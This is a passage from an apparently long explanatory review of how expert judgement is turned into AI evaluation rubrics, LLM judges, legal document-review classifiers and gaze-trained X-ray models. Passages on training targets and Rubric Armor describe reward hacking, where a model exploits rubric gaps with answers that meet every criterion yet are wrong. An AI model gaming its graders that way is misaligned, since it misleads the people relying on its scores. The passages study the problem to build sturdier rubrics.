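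The threshold of ten came from an experiment in which physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases and a separate group of physicians graded them. On average, the answers met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The 11 language models in the study met between 40% and 52%. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.1 graded the models' answers. But GPT-5.1 graded more strictly than the physicians did, so the change of grader probably doesn't explain the models' higher scores.

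The physicians' answers left out about two-thirds of the criteria that other physicians listed. The physicians may have been in a hurry, and most of the group that wrote and scored the answers were residents, who are still in training. But the tasks also differ, because someone answering a patient picks the few things that matter most, while someone writing criteria for ClinConsensus had 30 places to fill. The resulting list is a better guide to what physicians consider relevant than to what they consider most important.

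HealthBench may have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) compared answers written by physicians with answers from a model told to satisfy the criteria for an unrelated question. The physicians' criteria gave the physician's answer the higher score only about 60% of the time. Some of the model's answers were probably good despite the instruction, but a rubric that captured what physicians value should have favored the physicians' answers more often.

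### Where physicians disagree

OpenAI also asked physicians to grade answers against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. In 94% of cases, two physicians had judged the same answer against the same criterion. Overall, the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

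The physicians' 77.5% agreement is only moderately better than chance. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who gave out that share of passes at random would agree in about 65% of cases. OpenAI's own analysis put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, and found the same range between physicians and models. Those figures are probably lower because the measure gives met and unmet criteria equal weight.

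Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the grades, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Replacing the strictest graders would therefore change very little, and so would matching physicians to their specialties, as far as the data can show.

Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a question was ambiguous or left out something the physician needed to know. When the question was clear but the medical facts were uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4%, almost the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). Presumably physicians can agree that nobody knows the best treatment and then check whether the answer admits it, but find it harder to agree on how an answer should deal with a patient who hasn't mentioned his other medicines. Clearer questions would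 reduce disagreement only somewhat, because this factor explained about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

Some of the rest may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves, as Goldberg found psychologists were. No physician graded the same answer twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with a borderline abnormality agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

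All these figures are about applying criteria that somebody else had chosen, so they do not show whether the physicians would have chosen the same ones. There is much less evidence about that, partly because most projects settle disagreements over criteria before they publish the rubric.

### Models that apply the criteria

Once a rubric is finished, people rarely grade with it because there are too many outputs. A language model, which researchers call a judge, does the grading instead. If the judge misapplies the criteria, the experts' work in writing them is wasted.

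*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether judges respond to a criterion's meaning. The researchers took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from two open models, Gemma and Llama, and had a small model, Mistral-7B, rewrite the criteria to mean the opposite. An answer that met the original criterion should fail the reversed one, and vice versa. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma and 32.2% for Llama. The researchers checked the pairs by hand, but some may still have been faulty. Even so, the judges seem to have been grading largely on a general impression of the answer.

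Zheng and colleagues obtained better results by training a judge on physicians' decisions. They gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, 52,209 examples, each with a criterion, an answer and a physician's verdict. They then compared the trained judge's verdicts with those of two groups of physicians, on answers from models not used in the training. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the trained judge scored 0.83 on average, the untrained version 0.78 and GPT-5.1 0.76. The two groups' agreement with each other averaged 0.77.

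The trained judge may have learned only how lenient physicians are. GPT-5.1 marked 37% of criteria as met, compared with 51% and 54% for the two groups. But how lenient to be is part of what a written criterion leaves out. For example, a criterion may require an answer to "include follow-up advice", but a physician still has to decide whether "see your doctor if it gets worse" is enough. A model can learn where physicians draw that line from thousands of their verdicts, even if no physician has described it.

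### Criteria that change during grading

People often discover what they want from an output only after they have seen some. Shreya Shankar and her colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of software developers writing criteria to check the outputs of language models. The developers revised their criteria quickly as they graded, and thinking about real outputs helped them. Teachers similarly update a marking scheme as they come across common mistakes. Shankar's group also noted that criteria come to depend on the model and instructions that produced the outputs, so people may have to revise the criteria again if they replace the model.

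Drift is a problem for any procedure in which experts write a rubric first and a machine applies it afterwards. Suppose a dietitian writes criteria for meal plans for people with diabetes, listing carbohydrates, portion sizes and drug interactions. Then she reads twenty plans and finds that several depend on ingredients her patients can't afford. She already knew that cost mattered and would have said so if asked, but she didn't think of it until she saw a bad plan. Collins calls this relational knowledge, and reading the outputs draws it out as an interviewer's questions would.

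In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked experts in nutrition and mathematics teaching, ordinary users, and five language models to write criteria for the same tasks. They wrote their first criteria from the prompt alone, then revised them after reading the output. The experts' first criteria concerned facts, misconceptions and what would help the person in the long run. Ordinary users cared more about whether the answer was easy to use, and the models' criteria concerned whether the output had followed the prompt.

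Experts, ordinary users and models all changed their criteria after seeing outputs, and their lists became more alike because they all began to write about features of those outputs. Experts added criteria in response to errors and ordinary users in response to gaps, but the models did neither. Szymanski and colleagues warn that a model that writes criteria from a flawed output may build the flaws into the standard.

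People run a similar risk when they revise criteria after seeing outputs. A revised criterion may express something the expert cared about all along, or it may fit only the few outputs they saw. An expert who reads twenty long-winded answers may add a rule about brevity that makes no sense for the next model, which is terse. The obvious test is to apply the revised criteria to new outputs, preferably from another model, and see whether the expert still agrees with the results. It also seems wise to keep the first list, because the experts in this study did much of their most distinctive work before any output had narrowed their attention.

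Criteria for single scores are even harder to set in advance. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool for people who want a model to score outputs. They need criteria that separate a 3 from a 4, and they can find these only by comparing outputs they have given each score. The criteria must also cover every output, including odd ones, and become more complicated as the outputs become more varied.

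### From interviews to an automated judge

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete procedure for turning experts' knowledge into an automated judge, with news reporting as the first application. All five authors list an affiliation with Forum AI, which builds the judges, so the company is in effect reporting on its own product.

The procedure begins with interviews in which senior practitioners are shown real outputs from AI systems and asked about the cues and comparisons behind their verdicts. The approach is adapted from interview methods that Klein and others developed. A small group of in-house experts then looks for patterns across the transcripts and drafts a set of standards, each with a rating scale and a space for the rater's reasons. The group tries the draft on examples and revises it until outside experts can apply it consistently.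 Revising at this stage lets the group make use of criteria drift, the change in people's criteria as they judge more examples.

A different pool of experts then labels a set of outputs. If two of them disagree, a senior expert decides. Frequent disagreement over one standard suggests that its wording is unclear, and the group rewrites it. When experts understand a standard but still disagree, a larger group discusses the case and, if necessary, votes.

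After that the standards are fixed, so engineers may change the judge but not the meaning of the labels. They build the judge, compare its verdicts with the experts' labels, and adjust it where agreement is worst. They repeat the comparison and adjustment until the judge stops improving or agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. Ordinary code handles the steps that need no judgement, such as adding up scores.

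For news, the standards cover source quality, factual accuracy and neutrality, and the paper reports results for source quality and neutrality. The judge sorts each source into one of six types, from primary documents to informal posts, and flags outlets under state control. To assess neutrality, the judge first classifies the user's request, because the right answer depends on what the user asked for. If a user asks for arguments in favor of a policy, an answer that gives only those arguments counts as neutral, but a refusal does not.

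The table shows how well two experts agreed with each other and how well the judge matched the final labels, on cases held back from its development. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance. Guessing would score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. Goldfarb and colleagues wanted an alpha of at least 0.67. F1 combines how often the judge is right when it applies a label with how many of the true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

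| Standard | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge against experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The experts agreed most on the most factual question and least on the most political one, where agreement fell just short of the target. The two columns use different measures, so a higher number on the right does not mean the judge was more consistent than the experts. The test sets were small, with about 100 to 160 items each.

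High agreement shows that the standards are clear, but clear standards can still be bad ones. Two experts can easily agree that an outlet is state-controlled, even if that flag is a poor guide to quality. The panel chose to flag Russia's RT but not the BBC, which it regards as publicly funded and editorially independent. Many journalists would make the same choice, but the agreement figures don't show whether it is right. Goldfarb and colleagues say that another panel of equal standing might have produced different standards, and that reducing every disagreement to one label discards information.

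They also compared their judge with two that AI coding agents built without expert help. The expert-guided judge was far better at spotting sources that the experts considered bad. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.79, against 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code. The comparison was uneven, which weakens it as evidence that expert criteria matter. The agents had a short description of the task, some unlabelled examples and one chance to revise their work. The expert-guided judge had been tuned repeatedly against experts' labels, and the experts' own categories defined what counted as bad. The gap could therefore come from the written standards, the labels or more rounds of work. The paper leaves experiments that would separate these explanations for later.

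The expert-guided judge did much less well at rating the overall quality of an answer's sources. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts', though this was still more than twice the figure for either agent. A judge can apparently classify individual sources well and still rate them rather unreliably as a whole.

Some kinds of judgement may also be hard to capture in general standards. *Expert-in-the-Loop*, a post on Forum AI's blog, reports that experts' judgements of bias carry over between stories on a broad topic such as global conflicts, but that judgements of editorial significance, meaning how much a piece of news matters, needed experts on the particular conflict. The post gives no data, and the company sells access to experts. The claim is still plausible, because a rule for spotting loaded language can apply to any war, but someone has to know the particular war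 to judge whether the capture of a village matters.

### Can models choose the criteria?

Experts can't write a rubric for every question people ask a language model, so developers often have a model write the criteria. These criteria can be poor even when they look thorough.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much it matters who writes the criteria. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each question without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only the criteria both supported. Most of the merged lists had four to six yes-or-no criteria. Each model then picked the better answer in each pair with no criteria, with criteria it had written itself, and with the human criteria. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got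 right, for five of the seven models tested.

| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

With human criteria, accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-v3.2 than with the model's own criteria, and 22 to 28 points higher for the other models. The judge was the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the criteria. Extra computing did not make up the difference. Gemini-3-Flash scored about 57% no matter how many sets of criteria it generated, but 75% with two human criteria picked at random.

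In two of the examples, the model wrote criteria for doing the task but overlooked whether anyone could do it as stated. One user asked for Java code to convert any query from one database language to another, "to handle all the cases". The human criteria required an answer to admit that this is unrealistic and to say which cases it covers. The model's criteria called for particular software libraries and a particular design, so the model preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything. Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year". The annotators wanted the answer to ask for the interest rate. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic, and the model chose an answer that used a made-up rate of 3%.

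Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of the human criteria the generated ones matched. The best of five methods, which starts from general criteria written by people, matched 53.8%. It produced an average of 14.6 criteria per question, and about ten of them matched none of the human criteria. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched ones hallucinations, which is too harsh. Some were trivial or wrong, but others may have been sensible points that the annotators did not think of or could not agree on.

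Using the human criteria as the reference affects all the study's results, because people also decided which answer in each pair was better. Human criteria were therefore likely to predict those decisions better than a model's criteria, even where the model's were reasonable. The annotators wrote their criteria without seeing the answers, so they at least could not fit the criteria to an answer they already preferred.

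Zhang and colleagues kept pairs that were hard in at least one of three ways: the question had several requirements, the worse answer looked better on the surface, or judges tended to reason badly about it. In many pairs the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. This explains why some judges without criteria did worse than chance. Human criteria gave a 27-point benefit on these questions, which were selected to be misleading, and probably help less on a typical question. Much stronger models have appeared since the test, so the figures may no longer describe the best models.

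Even with human criteria, the judges got at least 15% of pairs wrong, and some of the mistakes were strange. In one case, the judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the criteria required but chose it anyway because its explanation was better, treating an essential requirement as one consideration among several. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking some criteria as binding, which would restore part of the information that HealthBench's weights provide.

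Models write better criteria when shown examples from experts. In *RubricRAG* (2026), Dhole found that a small model, Qwen3-14B, wrote criteria quite unlike the physicians' when given only the question, but much closer to theirs when also shown physicians' criteria for similar questions. Experts can therefore write criteria for some questions and have a model extend them to related ones, although the model still depends on the experts having covered something similar.

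In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved a model's criteria without any expert. One copy of the model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. For instance, if the only criterion is that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer can add that Paris is in Asia and still get full marks. Another copy then revises the criteria to catch the error, and the two alternate for up to seven rounds. On nine sets of answer pairs, the revised criteria favored the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for criteria written directly from the question.

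Both parts of the method helped. Accuracy was 71.7% when the model imagined weaknesses without writing out answers, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to cheat. Models, like people, seem to write better criteria after looking at specific bad answers. But a model can only repair faults it can detect. If it lacks the information that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy, more rounds will not produce a criterion about that danger.

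### Testing criteria by editing answers

One weakness of matching lists of criteria, as Zhang and colleagues did, is that two criteria may use different words but have the same effect, or sound alike but differ in a detail that matters. Skalnes and colleagues found that a standard matching score for the same model-written rubrics fell from about 0.5 to 0.1 when they changed the definition of a match.

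In their alternative, which they call interventional transfer, they have a model edit an answer as little as possible until it meets every criterion on one list. Then they check whether it also does better on the other list. They do the same with edits that make the answer fail every criterion. If the two lists capture the same idea of quality, scores on both should rise and fall together.

For edits that improve the answer, the measure is:

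transfer = (criteria met after the edit − criteria met before) ÷ criteria failed before

Suppose an answer meets two of the four criteria in a physician's rubric. A model then edits the answer to satisfy a rubric written by a model. The edited answer still meets those two physician's criteria and now meets a third, so the transfer is (3 − 2) ÷ 2, or 1/2. If the edit had also made the answer fail one of the two criteria it first met, the gain and the loss would cancel and the transfer would be zero.

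For edits that make the answer worse, the measure is the net number of criteria lost divided by the number met at the start. Both measures pool all the questions before dividing. If a second answer failed five criteria and the edit fixed none of them, the transfer for the two answers together would be 1/7.

Skalnes and colleagues used 105 HealthBench questions, 15 from each of seven themes, with answers from GPT-5.6-Terra. Qwen3.8-27B, Deepseek-V4-Flash and Opus-5 wrote the competing rubrics. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded each answer three times, and the majority verdict counted. The study ignored the physicians' weights and treated each rubric as a plain checklist.

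| Edit to the answer | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Fail all the model's criteria | Lost 55–70% of the physicians' criteria it had met |
| Fail all the physicians' criteria | Lost 40–65% of the model's criteria it had met |
| Meet all the model's criteria | Gained 11% of the physicians' criteria it had failed, with Opus-5; no clear gain with the other two |
| Meet all the physicians' criteria | Clear gain only with Qwen3.8-27B |

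Changes that made an answer worse by one rubric therefore made it much worse by the other, but changes that made it better by one hardly improved it by the other. Older comparison methods did not detect this difference and rated all three models' rubrics as middling.

Part of the result may come from changes in the answers' length. Answers edited to fail all the model's criteria kept only 42% of their original length on average, and an answer that loses more than half its words will do badly on almost any checklist. But the pattern remained when Skalnes and colleagues made edits for one criterion at a time, and the harmful ones shortened the answers by only 8%. When an edit broke a model-written criterion, none of the physicians' criteria changed from met to failed in 47–57% of cases. When an edit fixed one, none changed from failed to met in 82–87% of cases.

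The likely reason is that physicians and models list many of the same obvious points, which a good answer already covers. The points it misses are less obvious, and the lists overlap less on those. Skalnes and colleagues found some support for this. On a scale from 0 to 9, the similarity between a model's criterion and the closest criterion from a physician averaged about 4.5 if the answer met the criterion and 3.5 if it did not. The model that writes the answers and the model that writes the criteria may also overlook the same things, though the study did not test that. The asymmetry disappeared with answers from two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

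### Alarms and training targets

A company could use model-written criteria to detect declines in the quality of its system's answers. It would score a sample every day and investigate if the scores dropped, perhaps after someone had changed the system's instructions. The transfer results support this use for large declines. If answers suddenly failed most of the model-written criteria, physicians would probably find them much worse too.

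Small declines are harder to interpret. About half of the model's criteria had no counterpart on the physicians' list that moved, so an alarm that went off whenever one criterion failed would often report something physicians had not thought worth listing. It could also miss a single serious omission. If answers stopped telling people with chest pain to call an ambulance, the alarm would go off only if the model had listed that advice as a criterion.

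The results are less encouraging for training, in which developers adjust a model to raise its score on the criteria. Meeting all of Opus-5's criteria fixed only about one in nine of the failures that physicians' criteria had identified, and meeting the other models' criteria had no clear effect on those failures. Gaps in a rubric are also a bigger problem in training than in monitoring. A model in training tries many answers and repeats whatever scores well, so it is likely to find the gaps, as with the answer that puts Paris in Asia. Researchers call this reward hacking.

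Still, training on thousands of rubrics may do more than one minimal edit, because a model may pick up general habits, such as asking for missing information, that also help on criteria it has never seen. Skalnes and colleagues mention earlier studies in which training on model-written rubrics raised scores on expert-written ones, and Yang and colleagues' repaired criteria gave the best training results in 13 of 15 comparisons. The 11% figure also counts all failures equally, so without the physicians' weights, nobody can tell whether the edits fixed the dangerous failures or the trivial ones.

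Model-written criteria are therefore most useful for the obvious requirements, which good models mostly meet already. Experts with only a few hours could leave these requirements to a model. They would probably add more by reading answers that pass all the model's criteria and writing down what is still wrong with them.

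## Learning relevance from experts' labels, marks and gaze

Experts can also teach a model what matters without writing any criteria. A radiologist who grades a chest X-ray as severe labels the whole case. If she outlines the shadow that decided the grade, she also marks the evidence. An eye tracker, a camera that follows her gaze, can record where she looked before deciding, with no extra effort from her. The model has to work out the rule from these examples. Labels are the most common of the three, and researchers in legal document review have measured for more than 15 years how much a program can learn from them.

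### How lawyers train a document search

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A company may have to search millions of e-mails, and often fewer than 2% of them are relevant. Lawyers judge a search by its recall and by its precision, which is the share of selected documents that are relevant.

Lawyers can badly overestimate how many of the relevant documents their searches find. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 1985 experiment in which experienced lawyers believed that their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found about 20%.

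Having people read everything doesn't guarantee a good result either. In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) used data from a public competition in which teams searched about 836,000 documents from the energy company Enron. On five requests, two teams that used software averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision, although people read only 1.9% of the documents. Grossman and Cormack estimated from samples read by law students and professional reviewers that a full manual review would have reached 59.3% recall and 31.7% precision.

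The difference in recall could be due to chance, but the difference in precision could not. Grossman and Cormack had picked these two teams out of eleven as the most likely to prove their point. One team was Cormack's own, and the other used no machine learning.

They also looked at 211 relevant documents that the professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests, and judged 65% of the misses to be plain mistakes and only 4% to be debatable. In one of the plain mistakes, a reviewer looking for documents about shredding rejected an e-mail whose writer planned to be shredding until 11 a.m. Most of the errors therefore came from carelessness or from misreading the instructions, and a program that learns from many labels can average out some of the careless errors.

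In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2014) tested a way of training such a program. A lawyer labels 1,000 documents from a keyword search as relevant or not. The program breaks each document into overlapping pieces of four characters and learns a weight for every piece, so that relevant documents get high total scores. It then scores the rest of the collection, and the lawyer labels the 1,000 documents with the highest scores. The program retrains on all the labels, and the process repeats until the lawyer decides that further searching isn't worthwhile. This is active learning, as in the searches for anomalies, but it starts from what lawyers call relevant rather than from what is rare.

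In simulations of eight reviews, this procedure needed between 4,000 and 18,000 labels to reach 75% recall. Training on randomly chosen documents needed between 7,000 and 99,000, even when Cormack and Grossman used hindsight to pick the best size for the training set. The opening keyword search mattered too. In one collection, where only one document in 400 was relevant, a random set of 1,000 documents used instead of the search contained two relevant ones. From that start, the program reached 75% recall only after the simulated lawyer had labelled 637,000 documents, most of the collection.

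### Labels against written instructions

A language model can sort documents without any labels, because a lawyer can describe in a prompt what counts as relevant. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of this method with an older program that learns from labels, using 45,004 documents from an archive about the opioid industry. A language model tool found 88% of the relevant documents, while a 24-person team using the older program found 64%. Cameron predicted in *Gen AI TAR* that every vendor would be showing customers these numbers within days.

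In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data and found the comparison unfair. The original study counted every document the language model selected, but counted the older program's selections only if junior lawyers also approved them. The table shows the recall of both tools under the same conditions, as judged by a senior expert.

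| Who decides what is relevant | Language model | Older program |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 88% | 97% |
| Junior lawyers, from the program's selection | 60% | 64% |

Redgrave's headline compared the 88% with the 64%. The junior lawyers had rejected about a third of the documents the expert considered relevant, so no tool could do much better than 64% if the junior lawyers made the final decisions.

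The older program's 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the program selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. Cormack and Grossman's own method is a better comparison. They trained it on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' labels, and its recall and precision were about the same as the language model's. It also agreed with the expert slightly more than the junior lawyers did. Of the documents that either the expert or the junior lawyers called relevant, they agreed on 32%. The figure was 36% for Cormack and Grossman's method and 42% for the language model on its stricter setting. However, the expert had found only 73 relevant documents in a random sample of 1,000, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

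In this case, 2,000 ordinary labels worked about as well as one carefully written prompt. This may not hold in other cases. Newspapers covered the opioid lawsuits heavily, which may have helped the language model, and nobody outside the firm has seen the prompt. Cormack and Grossman were also testing a method they had invented.

A label leaves out the reason for the judgement and how much the document matters. A memo that could decide the case and a routine invoice may both get the label "relevant".

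### Auditing what the search missed

Lawyers would need to find every relevant document to calculate recall exactly, so they estimate it by sampling the documents they set aside. The share of set-aside documents that are relevant is called elusion.

Suppose that a company has 100,000 documents. Its lawyers review the 10,000 that the program ranks highest and find 4,500 relevant ones. They then draw 1,000 documents at random from the 90,000 they set aside, read them, and find 5 that are relevant. Elusion is 0.5%, which implies about 450 missed documents among the 90,000:

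recall = 4,500 ÷ (4,500 + 450) = 91%

The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only five relevant documents. The 95% range for the true rate is about 0.16% to 1.16%, or roughly 150 to 1,050 missed documents, so recall could be from about 81% to 97%. If the lawyers read 4,000 documents and found 20 relevant ones, the estimate would stay the same, but the range for recall would narrow to about 87% to 94%.

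A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss a large share of the relevant documents. If the lawyers had found only 500 relevant documents, the same elusion rate of 5 in 1,000 would mean they had missed 450, for a recall of 500 ÷ 950, or 53%. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the company that sells both tools in the Redgrave study, give the same warning about collections where few documents are relevant.

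The audit also depends on the people who read the sample. If they overlook a third of the relevant documents, as the junior lawyers did by the expert's standard, and find five, the sample probably contained seven or eight. Recall also counts every document equally, so a search with 91% recall may still have missed the memo that decides the case. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore recommend reading the missed documents for patterns as well as counting them, and they reject the common view that a review is complete once recall passes 75% or 80%.

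### Marking the evidence

A label on a long document doesn't show a program which of the hundreds of words mattered. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, began the practice of having people highlight the words that mattered. Their program had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One of the three researchers went through 1,800 reviews and highlighted about eight or nine phrases in each that supported its verdict, such as "the romance was enchanting".

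For each highlighted phrase, the program makes a copy of the review without it. Training then adds a requirement to the usual one of getting the labels right:

score of the full review − score of the copy ≥ a fixed margin

For negative reviews, the signs are reversed. Suppose a positive review scores 1.2, the copy without "the romance was enchanting" scores 1.1, and the margin is 0.5. The program labels the review correctly but gives the phrase too little weight, so it must raise the weights of those words until deleting them lowers the score by at least 0.5. The program can break this requirement, with a penalty, if it conflicts with other examples.

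With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. But of the four people Zaidan and colleagues timed, three took roughly twice as long to label a review and highlight phrases as to label it alone, and the fourth took more than four times as long. They could have used that time to label more reviews. Training on 800 reviews with highlights gave an accuracy of 89.3%, against 88.5% for 1,600 reviews without them, a difference of less than two reviews on the 200-review test set. For the same amount of work, highlights and extra labels were about equally useful, and highlights were most valuable when there were no more reviews to label.

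A much larger recent test favours labels. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, trained two versions of a language model to identify from pathology reports which of 69 sites a cancer had started in. Specialists had highlighted the words that supported the diagnosis, typically about 14 words in a report of nearly 600. Metzner's group added each highlight to the training data as a short extra example with the same label as the full report. The table gives F1 averaged over the 69 sites, so rare cancers count as much as common ones.

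| Training data | Standard model | Model with added phrase attention |
|---|---|---|
| 87,252 labelled reports | .567 | .597 |
| The same, plus 96,679 highlights | .571 | .617 |
| The same, plus 96,679 more labelled reports | .611 | .625 |

Highlights added .004 for one model and .020 for the other, while the same number of new reports added .044 and .028. Metzner and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants accuracy should pay experts to label more reports. That is reasonable if new reports are plentiful, but the comparison matches the number of examples, not the hours of work. A specialist who has just read a report can highlight 14 words in seconds, whereas labeling a new report means reading another 600 words. How the highlights were used in training may also matter, although in preliminary tests the group got worse results when it used them to direct the model's attention or as labels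 on single words.

Experts can mark images in the same way by outlining a region, but deleting the region is harder than deleting a phrase. Zaidan and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 8, whose crossing in the middle distinguishes it from a 0. Turning those pixels white removes the crossing but also creates a new shape that the model may respond to. Researchers can instead train the model to predict the outline, or guide its attention towards the outlined region.

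A mark shows where the evidence is but not which conclusion it supports. Two of Zaidan's annotators highlighted the same words in a film review, one to support a positive verdict and the other a negative one. The review admitted the film's "numerous flaws" before saying that it all came together. An expert also can't easily highlight something that is absent, such as the missing cry that can warn a nurse of infection in a premature baby.

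### Following radiologists' eyes

Zaidan and colleagues suggested that eye tracking might one day collect such evidence without slowing anyone down. Most of the recent work is on chest X-rays. An eye tracker records fixations, which are the points where the reader's eyes came to rest, and how long each one lasted.

Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *GazeRIB*, used recordings of five radiologists and three residents who had each read the same 80 X-rays up to nine times. For each reading, a program kept the X-ray visible around the fixations and blacked out the rest. Long fixations and wide pupils made the visible patches larger:

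radius in pixels = 50 + (duration in milliseconds × pupil diameter in millimetres) ÷ 10

A fixation of 200 milliseconds with a 4-millimetre pupil therefore leaves a patch that has a radius of 130 pixels and fades towards its edge. On average, a reading kept about a fifth of the image.

The researchers trained seven kinds of neural network on these blacked-out images to grade lung disease from normal to severe. They then retrained only the final layers on the full X-rays, and tested the networks on 2,897 other X-rays that had no gaze data. The table shows the gain in percentage points over networks trained without gaze. The last two columns give results on X-rays from elsewhere, measured by AUC, which is how often a network ranks an abnormal X-ray above a normal one.

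| Gaze used in training | F1, same hospitals | AUC, first outside set | AUC, second outside set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader (average of eight) | +1.87 | +0.03 | −1.40 |
| Three residents | +5.85 | +1.93 | −0.45 |
| Five radiologists | +5.39 | +1.96 | −0.95 |
| All eight | +7.47 | +4.24 | +0.75 |

At the same hospitals, the gains from groups of readers were too large to be explained by chance, but the average gain from one reader could have been due to chance. On the second outside set, the only clear change in the table was the loss with a single reader's gaze. The type of network also made a large difference. Convolutional networks, an older design that builds up an image from small patches, gained 8 to 15 points of F1 from the gaze of all eight readers, while one of the two transformers did worse with gaze than without it.

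These gains can't all be credited to gaze, because the comparison networks were trained only in their final layers and the gaze networks in every layer, as Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge. A better control would train the whole network on the same 80 X-rays with random patches blacked out. The advantage of several readers over one is more convincing, because those networks were all trained the same way. More readers also meant more training images, but five radiologists supplied 68% more images than three residents and helped slightly less.

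Riju, Joy and Anwar (2025), in *Eyes on the Image*, trained a network to match its focus to radiologists' fixations while it learned to diagnose. This raised AUC by 4.4% and F1 by 13.3%. The correlation between the network's focus and the radiologists' gaze rose to only 0.306, so the network still focused largely on other places.

### Right labels for the wrong reasons

The main objection to learning from experts' examples is that a model can agree with the expert by using a feature the expert would reject. Such a model may fail when conditions change.

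One of the requests in the Enron data was for documents about football, including gambling on it. The keyword search that started the 2014 simulation looked for the word "football" or the name of an employee who had many e-mails about his fantasy league. The program's input included the sender of each message, so it could have learned to treat everything from this man as relevant, including his messages about gas contracts, and it would still have matched many of the labels.

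In a lawsuit this mistake would probably not last. The program would push the man's other e-mails to the top of the list, the lawyer would label them irrelevant, and the program would stop giving weight to his name. The program also has to work on only one collection. A blind spot is more dangerous than a false cue, because the lawyer never sees the documents that the program ranks low. Cormack and Grossman imagine a collection of a million e-mails and 100,000 spreadsheets, with 1% of each relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would contain about 100 spreadsheets, and the chance that none of them would be relevant is more than one in three. The program might then learn to treat every spreadsheet as irrelevant. Auditing a large enough sample of the documents set aside could expose this.

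The objection is much stronger when a model keeps running after the experts have stopped labelling, because nobody would correct a network that judged slides by how dark the stain was. Written instructions don't remove the problem, and *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) reports a similar weakness in language models that judge relevance.

Marks should help because they show the model which evidence the expert used, but Zaidan's requirement applies only to the highlighted words. If a lawyer highlights "football", the program must give that word some weight, but it doesn't have to give less weight to the employee's name. Researchers could restrict the program to the highlights, but it would then lose useful information. Zaidan and colleagues found that a program trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on everything except them.

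The results so far are modest. Metzner and colleagues compared models trained with specialists' highlights to models trained on extra reports, and found that the first group relied only slightly more on the kind of words the specialists had highlighted. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites another 2025 study in which guiding a model with highlights did not necessarily improve its results on a different kind of text.

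Blacking out the parts of an image that nobody looked at is a stricter remedy. If a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray indicates how ill its patients tend to be, a network can't learn from the stamp while it is blacked out, but may do so later, when its final layers train on full images. The method doesn't remove false cues from the places radiologists look at. For example, radiologists check the position of a breathing tube, and a network might learn to treat the tube as a sign of severe disease, which would fail for a patient who has severe disease but no tube.

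The gaze networks also had mixed results in outside tests, with a gain on one set of X-rays and no clear gain on the other. The gaze of the radiologist who helped most at the original hospitals ranked last of the eight on both outside sets. The patients, hospitals and label definitions all differed from the original ones, so these tests can't show whether false cues explain the results. An experiment could test that by planting a false cue in the training images and removing it from the test images.

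### Does looking at something show that it mattered?

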